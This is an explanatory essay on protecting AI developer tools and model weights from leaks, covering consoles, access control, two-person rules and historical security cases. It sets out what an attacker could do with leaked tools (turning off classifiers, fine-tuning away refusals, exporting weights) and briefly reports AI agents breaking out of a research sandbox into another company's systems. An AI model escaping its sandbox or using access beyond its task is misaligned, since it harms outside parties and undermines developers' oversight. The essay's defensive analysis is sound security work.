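# Securing AI systems against leaked developer tools, fine-tuning interfaces and administrator access

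## What developer tools can do, and what it means for them to leak

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, predicting a likely next piece from everything before it. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI keep their most capable models on machines they control and sell access to them over the internet. The companies' staff also have controls that customers don't see, including log viewers, pages for changing the model's instructions, services for retraining it, test environments and stop switches. A developer tool is any internal means of inspecting, changing, running or administering a model or the systems that serve it.

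These tools are a security problem because they do much of what an attacker would want to do. Anyone who can switch off a faulty filter can also switch off a working one, and the system may be unable to distinguish an engineer from someone who has stolen the engineer's password. A developer therefore has to decide how much effort to put into preventing unauthorized access and how much into limiting the damage if it happens. The balance depends largely on what each tool does.

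### How a model is served and maintained

A model's weights are the numbers that it learns in training and that determine how it behaves. The weights of a frontier model (one at least as capable as the best models of its time) take up terabytes of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND. Customers never receive the weights. They send text to an application programming interface (API), and an inference engine, the software that runs the model, uses the weights to compute a reply.

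Before the model computes a reply, the serving software puts a system prompt in front of the user's message. The system prompt is a standing instruction in ordinary language that sets the model's role and limits. A classifier, usually a smaller model that recognises dangerous content, may screen both the user's message and the model's reply. The software then logs the exchange, because engineers need a record to diagnose faults and spot abuse.

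A safeguard is anything in this chain that stops the model from giving harmful help, and its location matters. A report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers methods that alter the weights or the training process, such as filtering the training data, as well as classifiers and user monitoring, which work outside the model. The system prompt can also provide some protection. According to xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025), Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its system prompt contained the company's refusal policy, because the model then reasoned explicitly about the policy. A person who can edit that prompt can therefore remove part of the protection without changing the weights.

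Developers also need tools to maintain their models. A fine-tuning interface lets users train an existing model further on examples they supply, without giving them the weights. Customers use it to fit a model to a special task, and the developer's staff can use similar services to correct a model's behaviour. A code repository holds the software for training, serving and monitoring. Engineers want wide access to it because their work depends on other people's code. Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices said in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* that most of the company's code sat in a single repository, and that anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects unrelated to their own work. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared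 one does not contain the weights.

Developers also test models by letting them write and run code in sandboxes. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* defines a sandbox as something that limits what a program can access while it runs. After OpenAI's agents attacked another company in July 2026, OpenAI began to require stronger sandboxes for any research job that runs model-written code, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

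One administrative tool has an unusually full public description. OpenAI's *Control Room* presents a central system that tracks research jobs and stops them, and *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains how it works. Each job obtains an identifier, which the inference engine checks with the central service whenever the job requests output. Once a monitor orders a stop, the service marks the job as terminated and denies its later requests. The order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the engine relies on stored copies of recent permissions. If the service fails, all requests fail too. This is a sensible default for safety, but it also means that someone who gained control of such a tool could halt research, which would be harmful even if no model gave a dangerous answer.

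### Models with the refusals taken out

A reduced-refusal model is an internal version of a model from which the developer has removed some safeguards. Developers usually call it "helpful-only".

Developers make helpful-only models to measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. If an ordinary model declines to help testers with a dangerous laboratory procedure, they can't tell how much help it could give to someone who got past the refusal. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) cite a recent example in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*. Anthropic gave a helpful-only version of its model Claude Mythos Preview to participants in a virology trial, and compared them with people who had help from an older model and people who had no model's help. Anthropic also used helpful-only versions to measure raw ability to evade safeguards and run influence operations.

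Other internal models can have weak safeguards because their safety training is unfinished, as OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* points out. Some developers may also leave protections off for staff. Gioino's *'We can't trust them completely'* (2026) reports that two researchers, Alan Chan and Sam Manning, think this has happened many times, though this is their judgement and isn't based on a count.

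Attackers want this kind of access because it is enough on its own, with fewer safeguards left to defeat. Internal models can also be stronger than any on sale. Anthropic, for example, used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it. However, Delaney and colleagues think an internal model's weights are probably no easier for an outsider to steal than a public model's, and possibly harder. They worry mainly about people and AI systems that already have access.

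### Four things that can leak

A tool leaks when someone the developer did not authorise can use it or obtains what it contains. It also counts as a leak when an authorised person uses the tool for a forbidden purpose, because the system receives the same commands either way. A leak can mean any of four quite different losses, which call for different remedies.

**Knowledge** includes source code, internal documents, the names of servers and projects, and the methods a company uses to train its models. Once it leaks, nobody can take it back. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on training methods, stresses how easily such knowledge spreads. An important technique may be short enough to explain in a conversation, and copies of it exist in code, in documents and in people's heads. The developer can instead make leaked knowledge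 less useful, for example by renaming servers or rewriting a filter whose rules have become public. Some techniques also lose their value when competitors discover them independently. Cryptographers go further. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when an attacker knows everything about it except a replaceable key. Users' conversations also belong in this category, but a developer has no way to make the personal details in them, such as a medical history, obsolete.

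**Credentials** are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove to a system that their holder is allowed to do something. Their theft is the easiest of the four losses to fix, if someone notices it, because the developer can cancel a stolen credential and issue another. Cancelling it does not undo what the thief has already done, and a thief who used the stolen key to create a second one still has the second. Credentials are also often stored inside other material. OpenAI notes that under the default settings of its coding sandbox, an AI agent may be able to read configuration files that contain keys.

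**The power an interface gives** is what the holder of a valid credential can do through it. This is distinct from the credential itself, since two engineers may carry identical security keys while one can read a single error message and the other can retrain the model. A developer can redesign these powers before any theft takes place. It can divide a power, so that a sensitive action needs a second person's approval (the two-person rule). It can also replace standing access, which an employee holds all the time, with permission for one task. OpenAI lists a reduction in standing privileges among its changes of August 2026.

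The owner of a model cannot take back its **weights** once someone has copied them. RAND observes that a thief needs only computing power and the model's architecture (its internal layout) to run the model without restrictions or monitoring. The thief may be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and in 2024 running a frontier model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (word fragments). The copy lacks every safeguard that worked outside the model. It keeps the refusals trained into the weights, but the thief can try to remove those with further training.

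Which of these is worst to lose depends on who takes it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that stolen weights are useful immediately, whereas a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds, if the thief has the computers, data and engineers to use it. The weights are likely to matter far more to a criminal group, while a rival state might prefer the method.

### An invented console

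Suppose a developer gives its on-call engineer, who answers alarms at night, a single web console. The engineer can use it to read conversations, edit the system prompt, turn off a classifier, start a fine-tuning job and export the weights.

Each function has a legitimate use. When an alarm goes off because the model is refusing ordinary questions about medicines, the engineer reads some of the failed conversations. The cause might be a badly worded line in the system prompt, which takes a minute to correct. It might also be a classifier that blocks every mention of a drug, and the quickest fix is to switch it off until morning. If the fault is in the model itself, a small fine-tuning job can correct it. Export exists because somebody once had to copy the model to a new data centre in a hurry.

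Now an attacker obtains the engineer's login.

| Console function | What the attacker gains | How the developer could undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Read conversations | Users' private affairs; any passwords that users typed in; a view of which requests the safeguards miss | Cancel the login to stop further reading. Nothing takes back what the attacker has read. The developer can warn users, who can change their passwords. |
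| Edit the system prompt | Control over the instructions for every customer's session, and with it weaker refusals or slanted answers | Restore the previous version, which takes minutes once someone notices. Replies that went out in the meantime stay out. |
| Turn off a classifier | Harmful answers that the classifier would have blocked, where the model does not itself refuse | Turn it on again, search the logs for what got through, and suspend the accounts involved. Any help already given remains given. |
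| Start a fine-tuning job | A variant of the model with weaker refusals, running at the developer's expense | Delete the variant and check that no product uses it. This works only while the variant stays on the developer's machines. |
| Export the weights | A private copy that needs no account and that no one can monitor or switch off | No remedy once a complete copy has left. |

The log viewer may expose a model's hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes on the way to an answer. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that this reasoning can contain information that the answer omits, which makes it especially valuable for training another model. OpenAI reports that prompts designed to extract such reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time in an internal test, and 0.2% of the time after it updated its safeguards. If the console's logs store the reasoning, a person with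 access to them could read it there without having to trick the model.

Exporting the weights is the most serious entry in the table, but also the slowest to carry out, which gives the defender time to stop it. If the weights fill 2 terabytes, copying them over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes about four and a half hours. If a colleague notices after one hour and cuts the connection, the attacker has 450 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the model. Capping outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second would lengthen the full copy to about eighteen and a half days, but reading one politician's conversations would still take only a few seconds.

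The console's designer can therefore restrict what the tools do, which a password policy does not cover. The console could let the engineer restore an earlier system prompt but not write a new one. It could turn the classifier back on automatically after ten minutes, and require a second person's approval for fine-tuning. Export could be removed from the console, since RAND notes that most uses of the weights do not require the freedom to read them in full. These restrictions would make it harder to fix an outage in the middle of the night, when the second person is asleep.

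### How tools get out

The login in the example could have reached the attacker by several routes.

- **Outside intrusion:** someone with no legitimate access exploits a flaw in the software or tricks an employee into giving up a password.
- **Supplier compromise:** the attacker breaks into a company whose software or services the developer uses, and comes in through that trusted connection.
- **Accident:** an employee publishes the wrong file, sets a permission too widely or says too much at a conference.
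- **Malicious employee:** a member of staff abuses access that the job requires, or passes it to somebody else.
- **Contractor:** a person on another firm's payroll holds similar access, as outside safety evaluators increasingly do. OpenAI gives its evaluators source code, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic promised one of its own evaluators "employee-like access" but held back model architectures as too likely to leak, according to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.
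- **AI agent:** a model that can act through software uses its access beyond its task, either through its own misbehaviour or because an attacker has manipulated it. OpenAI's staff can connect internal models to the company's chat system, code and infrastructure, the Chinese news site IT之家, in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, reported.

### The question in a form that has an answer

Whether a system is safe if its developer tools leak depends on the tool, the attacker and the harm in question. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues frame their work around what it would take to secure a given insight against an adversary of a given capability. For developer tools, the harm must also be specified, because an attacker can use a single tool to do several kinds of damage. Designing for leakage means building a system so that a stated attacker who holds a stated tool cannot cause a stated harm.

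Whether a developer tool is secure depends heavily on who the attacker is, what access they have and what they want to do. A thief with the on-call login cannot copy the weights if the console has no export function and the login opens nothing else. The same thief can read conversations, because that is what the console is for, and the developer can only limit how many and whose. If the attacker is instead a state intelligence service that has also recruited a server administrator, the missing export function may offer little protection. Developers therefore have to decide which attackers to defend against. The lab described in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires multi-party approval for its most sensitive assets and caps outgoing traffic. Its security aims to resist non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders, but was not designed for nation-states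 or sophisticated insiders. RAND's security levels similarly grade protection for weights by the attacker it can withstand.

There are three competing views on how developers should proceed. The first is that tools will leak sooner or later, so a deployed system should prevent even someone who has the tools from causing the worst harms. The second is that anyone who can repair a system can also break it, so developers should focus on keeping the tools from leaking. The third is that developers should decide separately for each tool, based on the attacker they expect and whether the damage is reversible, and use the most burdensome protections only where the damage would be permanent.

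## The case for assuming that the tools will leak

The view that developer tools will leak sooner or later is much older than AI. Designers of ciphers have worked from a similar assumption since the nineteenth century, and network engineers and makers of encrypted phones later adopted versions of it. People who hold this view argue that a secret many people share for years will probably get out, so a designer should work out beforehand what will still be safe when it does. They don't claim that guarding the tools is pointless.

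### Ciphers that the enemy may capture

The best-known statement of the idea is in Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire*, which a French military journal published in 1883. Kerckhoffs distinguished between a cipher that a few people use briefly for their letters and one that all the commanders of an army share indefinitely. Commanders in the field can't agree on a new method whenever they like, so he set six requirements for their system. It must be unbreakable in practice. The system itself must not need to be secret, and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Its users must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they wish. The other three requirements concern convenience, such as use by telegraph.

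Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to mean hiding the tables, codebooks and machines, but not the key. He worried about the number of people who held this material. Even if no clerk took bribes, he wrote, material in too many hands would be at risk in every battle that any of its holders fought. The need to protect it also kept ciphers in the hands of commanders-in-chief, when their subordinates needed them too. He mentions that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lérida.

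An AI developer's serving code, server names and filter rules correspond to the tables and machines. Many engineers need them, and they change slowly. The engineers' passwords and tokens correspond to the key.

Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people quote Kerckhoffs's requirement that a system stay secure in enemy hands, but often forget his requirement that the key be replaceable. Kerckhoffs doubted that armies would replace keys in time. Some officers argued that a weak cipher would do, because most orders lose their value within three or four hours and the army could always change the key. Kerckhoffs agreed that a changeable key was essential, but called it "un avantage trompeur", a deceptive advantage, which nobody could count on through a long campaign.

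Claude Shannon gave the rule a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He treated a cipher as a family of reversible transformations, with the key determining which one turns the message into coded text. He assumed that the enemy knows the whole family and the probability of each key, but not which key the sender chose. Shannon called this assumption "pessimistic and hence safe", and thought it realistic in the long run because a designer must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually. Under this assumption, a cipher with only one transformation gives no secrecy, because the enemy knows everything the intended reader knows.

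A cipher can still be weak even if its designer assumes that attackers know how it works. Someone who knows that a message uses simple letter substitution must still find the right key among 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possibilities. Yet Shannon calculated that about 30 letters of an encrypted English message are enough, in principle, to identify it.

### Networks with an intruder already inside

Network engineers call their version of the idea "assume breach". *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), guidance for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets it out. Organisations used to guard the border of their network and trust whoever was inside it, so an intruder who got past the border could move freely from one machine to another. A zero trust design assumes that an attacker is already inside and checks access as close as possible to each resource.

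In such a network, a program called the policy engine decides whether to grant each access request. It can consider who is asking, the condition of their device and whether the request fits their usual behaviour. A gateway in front of the resource enforces the decision. Permission to use one resource does not carry over to another, and each user should get only the powers that the task requires. If a developer built its network this way, the gateway might refuse a thief who had the on-call engineer's password because the request came from an unknown laptop. A thief who also had the engineer's laptop could open the console, but that login should not give access to anything else.

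Rose and colleagues describe risks that remain under zero trust. Someone with a human resources employee's credentials and work computer may still be able to read the employee database, because that employee is allowed to read it. An administrator who can edit the policy engine's rules may be able to make changes that nobody approved, so they recommend monitoring, logs and audits. They also warn that an attacker could trick a software agent into using its permissions on the attacker's behalf, and that such agents may log in with weaker proof of identity than a person has to give. Zero trust therefore limits how far an intruder can get from one tool to the next, but it does much less to limit the damage that someone with valid access to a tool can do with it. It also adds a new and powerful developer tool, the policy engine.

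### Keys kept for the police

The longest public argument about this problem concerns encryption. In 2014 and 2015 the director of the FBI, James Comey, and the British prime minister, David Cameron, wanted companies to keep a way to read encrypted messages when they received a lawful order. Fifteen computer scientists and security experts responded in *Keys under doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015). They accepted that police may carry out lawful surveillance but objected to building a permanent way in.

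One common proposal was key escrow, in which software encrypts each message with a fresh key and attaches two locked copies of that key. The recipient can unlock one, and a trusted escrow agent can unlock the other. When the police obtain a message and a warrant, the agent unlocks the key for them.

Abelson and colleagues raised three general problems with such schemes. First, escrow conflicts with forward secrecy, in which software uses a temporary key for each session and deletes it as soon as the session ends. An attacker who breaks into such a system can read traffic from the break-in until someone discovers it, but not earlier messages. With escrow, a thief who obtains the agent's key can read every message ever locked with it. Second, the extra machinery adds complexity, which creates new flaws, and it would be hard to test because police would normally use it covertly. Third, the escrow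 keys would be an unusually valuable target. Engineers would normally keep them offline or split them among several holders, but the police wanted access too quickly for that.

The paper's strongest example is from Greece, where unknown people used the lawful wiretapping interface in a Vodafone telephone switch for ten months in 2004 and 2005 to listen to 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. The paper also reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) examined switches built to comply with wiretapping rules and found security problems in every one submitted. These cases are good evidence that access built for trusted parties can reach other people. They don't show how often this happens, because they were chosen to support an argument and the paper doesn't count the interception systems that worked for years without a known break-in.

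Comey said the FBI wanted a "front door", with clear rules and court orders. He argued, reasonably, that companies would handle the security risks better if they designed for lawful access from the start than if they improvised after a request arrived. Abelson and colleagues replied that nobody had published a design detailed enough to test.

In February 2016, a US court ordered Apple to help the FBI open an iPhone used by one of the attackers in the San Bernardino shooting of the previous December. The FBI wanted Apple to write a version of the phone's operating system that would not erase the data after ten wrong passcodes or add delays between guesses, and would let a computer enter the guesses. According to Abelson and colleagues, the iPhone's hardware limited guesses to one every 80 milliseconds. At that rate a computer needs about 13 minutes to try all 10,000 four-digit codes and about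 22 hours to try all million six-digit ones, so the software limits provided most of the protection for a phone with a short passcode.

Apple refused to write the tool, arguing that anyone who obtained it could use it on other phones and that more requests would follow. The FBI replied that its request was much narrower than a master key. The order called for software that would run only on this phone, and Apple could keep the software on its own premises and destroy it after use.

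That reply answers much of Apple's objection. An iPhone accepts only system software that carries Apple's digital signature, so a thief could not easily adapt a version restricted to one phone without also stealing Apple's signing key, which the company already had to protect. Apple's point about further requests is harder to answer. A company can delete a tool after using it once, but using it for hundreds of warrants requires permanent staff, procedures and access, and starts to resemble the escrow system that Abelson and colleagues described. The government withdrew in March 2016 after an outside party opened the phone, so the court never ruled on Apple's objections.

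AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whether to add a function, such as weight export, to an internal console. Apple later designed its own AI servers, Private Cloud Compute, to give its administrators no way to read users' requests.

### A stolen exploit and an account console

EternalBlue was attack software that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. Security researchers attribute it to the NSA. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. In May, other attackers used it in WannaCry, a program that spread between computers by itself, encrypted their files and displayed a ransom demand. WannaCry reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals in Britain.

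If the attribution is right, one of the best-funded security organisations in the world failed to keep a highly sensitive tool secret. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March, a month before the tool became public, but many organisations had not installed it when WannaCry struck. This is a modern form of Kerckhoffs's deceptive advantage, because a replacement protects only the people who have switched to it.

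Twitter's breach in July 2020 is closer to the situation of an AI developer with an on-call console. Its employees used internal tools to maintain accounts, review content and handle reports of rule violations. More than 1,000 of them had access, according to a New York State Department of Financial Services report quoted in Chain Bulletin's *New York DFS Reveals Twitter Cybersecurity Issues*. The tools could be used to take over any user's account, IT World Canada reported from the same investigation.

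The attackers, led by a 17-year-old, telephoned Twitter employees and pretended to be from the company's IT department. TechTarget's *Twitter hackers posed as IT staff, used VPN issues as a lure* reports that they used problems with the staff's remote connections as a pretext. The first employee they deceived had no access to the administrative tools, so they needed the accounts of employees who did. FX News Group's *Investigation into Twitter hack targeting crypto firms* reports that four employees gave up their login details. The attackers then posted a bitcoin scam from the accounts of Barack Obama, Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk and others.

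The attackers stole about $118,000, according to SecurityWeek. Some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked further transfers to them. These blocks worked because they were outside Twitter, so nobody with Twitter's tools could switch them off. They limited one harm after the administrative tools had leaked, although this protection was partly accidental. The blocks did not help the people whose accounts the attackers had entered, some of whom also lost private information.

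The Twitter attack also supports the argument for concentrating on preventing leaks. Afterwards, Twitter reduced the number of employees with access to its internal tools, even though this slowed some of their work. With fewer authorised employees, an attacker has fewer people to try to deceive.

### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Suppose each holder of a credential has a probability p of losing it to an attacker in a given year, and the holders' risks are independent. With n holders, the probability that nobody loses one is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one person does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table uses p = 0.5% as an illustration, and the figure doesn't come from any survey.

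| Holders | At least one loss in a year | At least one loss in five years |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 22% |
| 100 | 39% | 92% |
| 500 | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 99% | over 99.9% |

If each of 500 holders has a 0.5% chance of a loss in a given year, the chance of at least one loss is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92%. The company should therefore expect a loss almost every year, even though each person would average 200 years between losses. Training that cut each person's risk tenfold, to 0.05%, would still leave about a 22% chance of a loss each year. Cutting the number of holders from 500 to 10 would lower the chance from 92% to about 5% with no improvement in anyone's habits.

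The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the risks are independent. The people who deceived Twitter's employees tried the same story on several of them, and a flaw in a company's login software could expose every account at once. If the whole 0.5% came from one shared flaw, the chance of any leak in a year would be only 0.5%, however many holders there were, but all 500 credentials would leak together. The expected number of stolen credentials is 2.5 a year in both cases. Real companies have both kinds of risk, so they should prepare for frequent small losses as well as a rare loss of every credential. Losing every credential would also defeat a rule that two people must approve each action.

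The table also treats all credentials as equal. It may be nearly certain that at least one of 500 logins to a log viewer will leak, while the chance of a leak from the three people who can copy the weights is small, about 1.5% over one year at the same 0.5% each. The arithmetic is a strong reason to expect leaks of widely held tools, but a much weaker reason to expect leaks of tools restricted to a few people. It is also a reason for developers to restrict access in this way.

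### Where the comparison with ciphers fails

The case for assuming a leak is strongest for knowledge and replaceable credentials. A developer gains a lot, with moderate effort, from filters that still work when outsiders have read their rules and from tokens that expire within an hour. Storing conversations for less time also limits what a leak exposes, much as forward secrecy does. Abelson and colleagues note that if the police need to look back over a year of data, a year of data is at risk. By the same logic, a developer that keeps conversations for 30 days instead of a year exposes about a twelfth as many to someone who steals access to the logs, though its own investigators also have fewer to search for past abuse.

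Weights don't fit the comparison well. Kerckhoffs could let the enemy capture the machine because its owner could make it useless by choosing a new key. Weights have no such key, so a copy works for the thief exactly as it works for the owner, as in Shannon's description of a cipher with only one transformation. A developer can encrypt the stored file and change that key, which helps if the thief takes only the encrypted file but not if the thief copies the weights after the serving machines have decrypted them. Training a better model will make the stolen one old, but the thief can still use it for whatever it could already do.

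A developer that literally assumed its weights would leak would therefore have to release or store only models that were safe in anyone's hands. It could try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data, or train the model to keep refusing harmful requests even after a thief trains it further. Kerckhoffs's rule can't establish that either method works, because that depends on how models behave.

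Redesign can't make a tool safe to leak if its ordinary function is the harm. EternalBlue existed to break into computers, so no redesign could have kept it useful to its owner and made it harmless in a thief's hands. The flaw it exploited had to be fixed on the victims' machines. A reduced-refusal model that answers questions about dangerous pathogens is similar, since its purpose is to answer what the public model refuses. The developer can make fewer of these tools, delete them after each test and keep the most dangerous subjects out of them where the test allows it. After a leak, however, any remaining protection depends on things the developer doesn't control, such as whether a laboratory supplier checks its customers.

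Supporters of this position sometimes treat preparing for a leak as if it guaranteed safety after any leak. Preparing means expecting a leak and having replaceable credentials, narrow powers and good alarms in place. None of the works the argument draws on guarantees safety against every attacker with every tool. Kerckhoffs's army still had to hide its key. Forward secrecy protects old messages, but an intruder can read new ones until someone notices. Zero trust still relies on whoever controls the policy engine being honest.

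Each of these designs works only while the attacker lacks something they need. A developer can apply the same test to its console. If the on-call login alone is enough to export the weights, anyone who steals it can take them. If export also requires a key held in a separate system that the login can't reach, the weights may stay safe if the login is stolen, but the developer still has to keep the key from leaking.

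## The case for keeping the tools from leaking

The case for putting prevention first starts with the tools that no redesign can make harmless. A copied set of weights works for anyone, and the access an engineer needs to repair a live system is also enough to wreck it. People who favour prevention argue that a developer should concentrate on controlling who can use such tools, because the developer can do little once they leak and because large technology companies have practised access control for years.

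Anthropic's protections against misuse of its model Claude Opus 4 depend on keeping the weights from being stolen. The company's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes classifiers that block help with biological weapons, and separate measures against theft, since a thief could run the model without the classifiers. Anthropic also acknowledges in its policy that its safeguards might be unable to pass its own tests if it released the weights or let untrusted users fine-tune the model without supervision.

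Engineers need some powerful tools because nobody can foresee every fault. A company can build a safe button for restarting a server or restoring yesterday's settings, but an emergency repair may need steps that no ready-made tool offers, as Barrett, Joyner and colleagues point out in *Design for Least Privilege*. Their chapter is part of *Building Secure and Reliable Systems* (Adkins, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), in which Google's engineers explain how to protect large systems from attackers and staff mistakes.

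The methods for prevention are also better tested. The experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 report on model weights largely agreed on which basic measures a developer needs, and overwhelmingly agreed that modern, well-run security infrastructure is valuable. They were much less sure about defences specific to AI, such as training a model to resist manipulated inputs, and RAND rated those defences as less reliable.

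Hardly anyone argues that preventing leaks is enough. Barrett and colleagues tell engineers to assume that any possible bad action will happen, advice that could come from the other camp. RAND wants two independent layers of security against criminal groups and disgruntled employees, in case one fails. The two camps disagree mostly about where additional engineering time should go.

### Few copies and few people

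RAND's advice for protecting weights begins with limiting the number of copies. Developers should keep the weights only on servers, never on laptops, and should not let people store them wherever they like. They should either use technical controls to block new copies or search their networks regularly for stray ones. One forgotten copy on a research server could make the protection around all the others useless. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it didn't distribute unreleased weights outside OpenAI and its partner Microsoft, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. Everyone else used the models through an API.

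RAND also wants fewer people to have access to the weights, but its experts disagreed about how few. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number drops to roughly the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or not worth the drawbacks.

A better interface can ease this dispute because most work with a model doesn't require reading its weights. A researcher who wants the model's answers to 10,000 test questions can send them to a program that holds the weights and returns only the answers. RAND recommends that such programs offer a few simple operations and contain as little outside code as possible. A company could then let hundreds of people use the model while only a handful could copy it.

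An insider-threat programme is meant to guard against misuse by people who still have access. RAND's suggestions include telling employees that the company monitors their interactions with the weights, giving them a way to report security risks, and hiring outside testers to attempt what a dishonest employee might.

This advice is much better suited to weights than to training methods, which can leak in a short conversation. For training methods, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mainly recommend compartmentalisation, which limits where a complete method exists and who may see it. This burdens researchers more, because they learn from one another's work.

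### One engineer's request

Suppose the on-call engineer wants to fix the overcautious medicines classifier by installing a corrected settings file, instead of switching it off until morning. At a company that combined the practices Google, RAND and Anthropic describe, her request might go as follows.

An employee logs in with a physical security key, a small device that proves her identity by signing a message from the website. The signature works only for the real site's address, so an attacker can't use one collected through a fake login page. She also has no code to read out to a caller who claims to be from the IT department, so the trick that worked on Twitter's staff would probably fail. RAND suggests requiring the key again for every sensitive action, or whenever about a minute has passed since the last check. Someone who sits down at her unlocked laptop then can't simply keep working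 under her name.

The system checks the laptop too, as in any zero trust network. Anthropic's laptops run only approved programs, which blocks less sophisticated malware.

The company now knows who she is, but she has no standing access to the classifier and must ask for permission for this task, which engineers call just-in-time access. Her request includes the number of the ticket that reports the fault, and a program checks that the ticket exists, is open and concerns this classifier. Barrett and colleagues prefer such references to typed reasons because software can check the references. For example, if a support worker cites a case number when opening a customer's payment details, a program can confirm that this customer opened the case.

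A refusal should reveal only as much as the user's role justifies. Detailed explanations help honest staff, but they also help an intruder work out which request would succeed. Barrett and colleagues suggest giving staff with some privileges a reference code to take to the security team.

Next, a colleague has to approve the request. He can judge it much better if the requester writes "install this settings file on the medicines classifier" rather than "administrator access for two hours". He must also feel free to refuse, which is hard if the person asking is his manager or is standing beside his desk. Barrett and colleagues warn that a system in which nobody can refuse is of little value. They recommend letting approvers refer a doubtful request to a security team afterwards, and having someone independent check a share of all approvals.

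For very risky actions, Google's engineers supplement a colleague's approval with a confirmation on a separate, locked-down phone. Colleagues usually work on similar laptops managed by the same central system, so an attacker who can break into one may be able to break into several, then make a request from one and approve it from another. The phone shows the engineer the action requested in her name, which goes ahead only if she confirms it. This protects against hacked laptops, but a dishonest engineer would confirm her own request, so the colleague's approval is still needed.

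Once an administrator has permission, she uses a tool that does one thing. The common alternative is to log in to the server and type commands, which would also let her read its data, stop it for good or replace its software. Barrett and colleagues describe one such tool, a short script that accepts a settings file, checks it and restarts the service. Someone who stole her access could still install a bad settings file, but could not use the script to do anything else. Google's reliability engineers want to go further and remove direct human access to live systems, so that people act only through tools that make predictable changes.

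The tool records the file's digital fingerprint, the ticket, both names and the time. RAND recommends storing such records in a system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow edits, which stops someone with the engineer's login from hiding what they did. Her permission expires after an hour or two.

Expiry greatly reduces the number of people with access at any moment. If 500 engineers each need access for two hours a week, about six have it at once, on average. But all 500 can still ask for it. A thief who has stolen an engineer's login, key and laptop can also file a ticket and request permission, so the defence depends on the ticket check and the colleague who reads the request.

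Anthropic uses a similar sequence for weights. An employee who needs access must use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at that time, and the permission then expires automatically. But in May 2025, the only insiders its standard covered were "basic" ones, meaning people without access to systems that process the weights. The standard excluded anyone who had lasting access to those systems or could request temporary access, so Anthropic did not claim to withstand determined misuse by the employees who could use this procedure.

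Access control is a mature practice, but a company may still apply it badly. In the same document, Anthropic listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" among its unfinished work. It reported simulated attacks and outside audits but gave no figures for how often the attacks succeeded.

In a more serious failure in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of its research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that the agents combined previously unknown software flaws with credentials that had leaked online. OpenAI now uses AI models to search its systems for excessive permissions and unintended connections, while people remain responsible for high-impact decisions.

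Developers can also test permissions directly. For example, a program can take on the on-call engineer's role and try to download a thousand conversations. The test passes if the system blocks the download. Barrett and colleagues recommend running such tests before changes to code or permissions take effect. They also warn that engineers who lack a proper place to test their work will test it on the live system and get around the controls, so an awkward control can make a system less secure.

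### How much a second approver helps

A second approver helps most when few people can approve. Take the earlier illustration, in which each person has an independent 0.5% chance of losing a login to an attacker in a year. An attacker who needs two logins succeeds only if at least two people lose theirs. With n people and a yearly risk p, that probability is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

The second term is the chance that nobody loses a login, and the third is the chance that exactly one person does.

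| People who can approve one another's requests | At least one stolen login in a year | At least two stolen logins in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 39% | 9% |
| 500 | 92% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 96% |

The rule reduces the yearly risk by a factor of about 45 in a group of 10, but by less than a quarter in a group of 500, because an attacker who can steal one login from so many people can probably steal two.

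The company can get most of the benefit while letting all 500 engineers keep the tool. If any engineer can make a request but one of 10 other people has to approve it, an attacker needs one login from each group. The probability of getting both in a year is about 92% × 4.9%, or 4.5%. The drawback is the approvers' workload. If each engineer makes two requests a week, each approver has to read 100 a week, or 20 a day, and may start to approve them without much thought.

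Careless approval can defeat the rule even if the attacker has only one stolen login. If an approver accepts a false request one time in 20, an attacker who can try ten times has a 40% chance of success. A refusal should therefore trigger an investigation, so that the attacker doesn't get ten attempts.

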